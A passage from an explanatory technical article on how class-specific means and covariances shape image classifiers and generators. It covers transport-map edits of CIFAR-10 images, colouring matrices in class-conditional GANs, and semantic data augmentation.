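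Averaging can undo this. The cluster at (0.5, 0.5) is equally far from both clusters of class 2, so CHaRS's soft matching would divide it evenly between them. The average of the two shifts would move it to (0, 0), on the boundary. Real clusters are rarely so symmetrical, but the example shows that a method can match distributions well and still edit individual vectors poorly.

### Giving images another class's statistics

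Belrose and colleagues applied the Gaussian transport map to pixels. They estimated the mean and covariance of each class of CIFAR-10 images and calculated a map from each class to every other, 90 in all. They used these maps to edit images and measured how often networks trained on ordinary images assigned the edited ones to the new class.

The edits worked only early in training. For ConvNeXt V2, their success rate peaked at over 40% after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, compared with 10% for guessing. It later fell, often to below 10%, as the networks came to depend on higher-order statistics.

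A simpler edit changed each pixel separately to match its marginal distribution in the new class, leaving the correlations between pixels largely intact. After a photograph of a Pekinese dog was edited to match the goldfish class, the dog was still easy to recognize, but its fur had a reddish tint. On CIFAR-10, this edit also made networks favour the new class early in training, with the largest effect after about 512 steps. So some of the full map's success probably came from the means and marginals rather than the covariance.

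### Colouring matrices in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To control the class of an image, a common method rescales and shifts each latent dimension of the generator by class-specific amounts. Siarohin, Sangineto and Sebe (2018), in *Whitening and Coloring Batch Transform for GANs*, replace the scales with a matrix, so each class can also mix dimensions:

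output = (Γ + Γ_class) × whitened vector + β + β_class

The matrix Γ and the shift β are the same for every class. All four terms are learned during training, and the generator applies this step before each convolutional layer.

The table compares versions by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID is the squared transport distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to an image network's latent vectors for real images and the other to its latent vectors for generated images.

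| Class-specific part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scales and shifts, without whitening | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| Diagonal matrix and shifts | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| Full matrix and shifts | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Full matrix and shifts, without the shared terms | 28.0 | 75.4 |

Diagonal and full matrices gave comparable results with ten classes, but diagonal matrices were much worse with 100. Siarohin and colleagues conclude that separate scales can't represent enough class information when there are many classes. Full matrices for each class also needed the shared terms to work well, probably because each class has few training images.

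This is evidence that class-specific mixing of dimensions helps generate images, but it doesn't show that correlations determine the class. Both versions have class-specific shifts, which can encode the class as a difference in means. Adding a diagonal matrix to a full shared one can also change the correlations, so they can still differ between classes in the diagonal version. FID pools all the classes, so a worse score could mean less realistic or less varied images rather than images of the wrong class. A more direct test would be to swap two classes' matrices in a trained generator without changing their shifts.

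### Using covariance to keep the class the same

*Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Networks* (2019) uses class covariance for almost the opposite purpose, to vary training examples without changing their labels. Its method adds Gaussian noise to the latent vector that enters a classifier's final layer. The noise has mean zero and covariance λΣ, where Σ is the covariance of the example's class and λ sets the noise's strength.

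Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation* why sampling changes from a class's covariance should produce sensible variations. Earlier work changed a car's colour by adding the difference between the average latent vectors of red and blue cars. Finding such directions by hand takes a lot of labelling, but a class's covariance captures many of them. If a class includes red and blue cars, it varies along the direction between their averages. Random noise could instead produce changes that make no sense for a car, such as making it "older" or giving it glasses.

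The method doesn't need to draw any samples. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average loss over infinitely many of them, which amounts to raising each rival class's score by:

½ λ (w_rival − w_true)ᵀ Σ (w_rival − w_true)

Here w is a class's weights in the final layer. The increase is large when the true class varies along the direction that distinguishes it from the rival. In the first example with four images, the dogs vary only at right angles to that direction, so their noise never changes the prediction and the increase is zero. The cats vary along it, so with λ = 0.5 the dog score rises by 1 for every cat. Sampling from a class's covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same, but training with this loss encourages the network to keep the variation out of the directions that distinguish the classes.

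Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements on several image datasets. The best variations may also differ between images of the same class, and *Fine-grained Recognition with Learnable Semantic Data Augmentation* (2023) predicts a separate covariance for each image.

A class's covariance can both identify the class and describe harmless variation within it. In the correlation example, suppose you add noise with half of class A's covariance to class A's vectors. The cloud gets wider, but its correlation is still 0.8, and the best rule still recognizes 79.5% of the vectors. If the noise has half of class B's covariance instead, it weakens the pattern that identifies class A, so the correlation falls to 0.27 and the rule recognizes only 59%.

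The effect also depends on the layer. Semantic augmentation acts just before a linear final layer, which can't use covariance differences, so variation there is harmless if it avoids the directions that affect the scores. In the generator, most of the colouring steps are followed by nonlinear layers, which can turn a difference in correlations into a visible difference between images.
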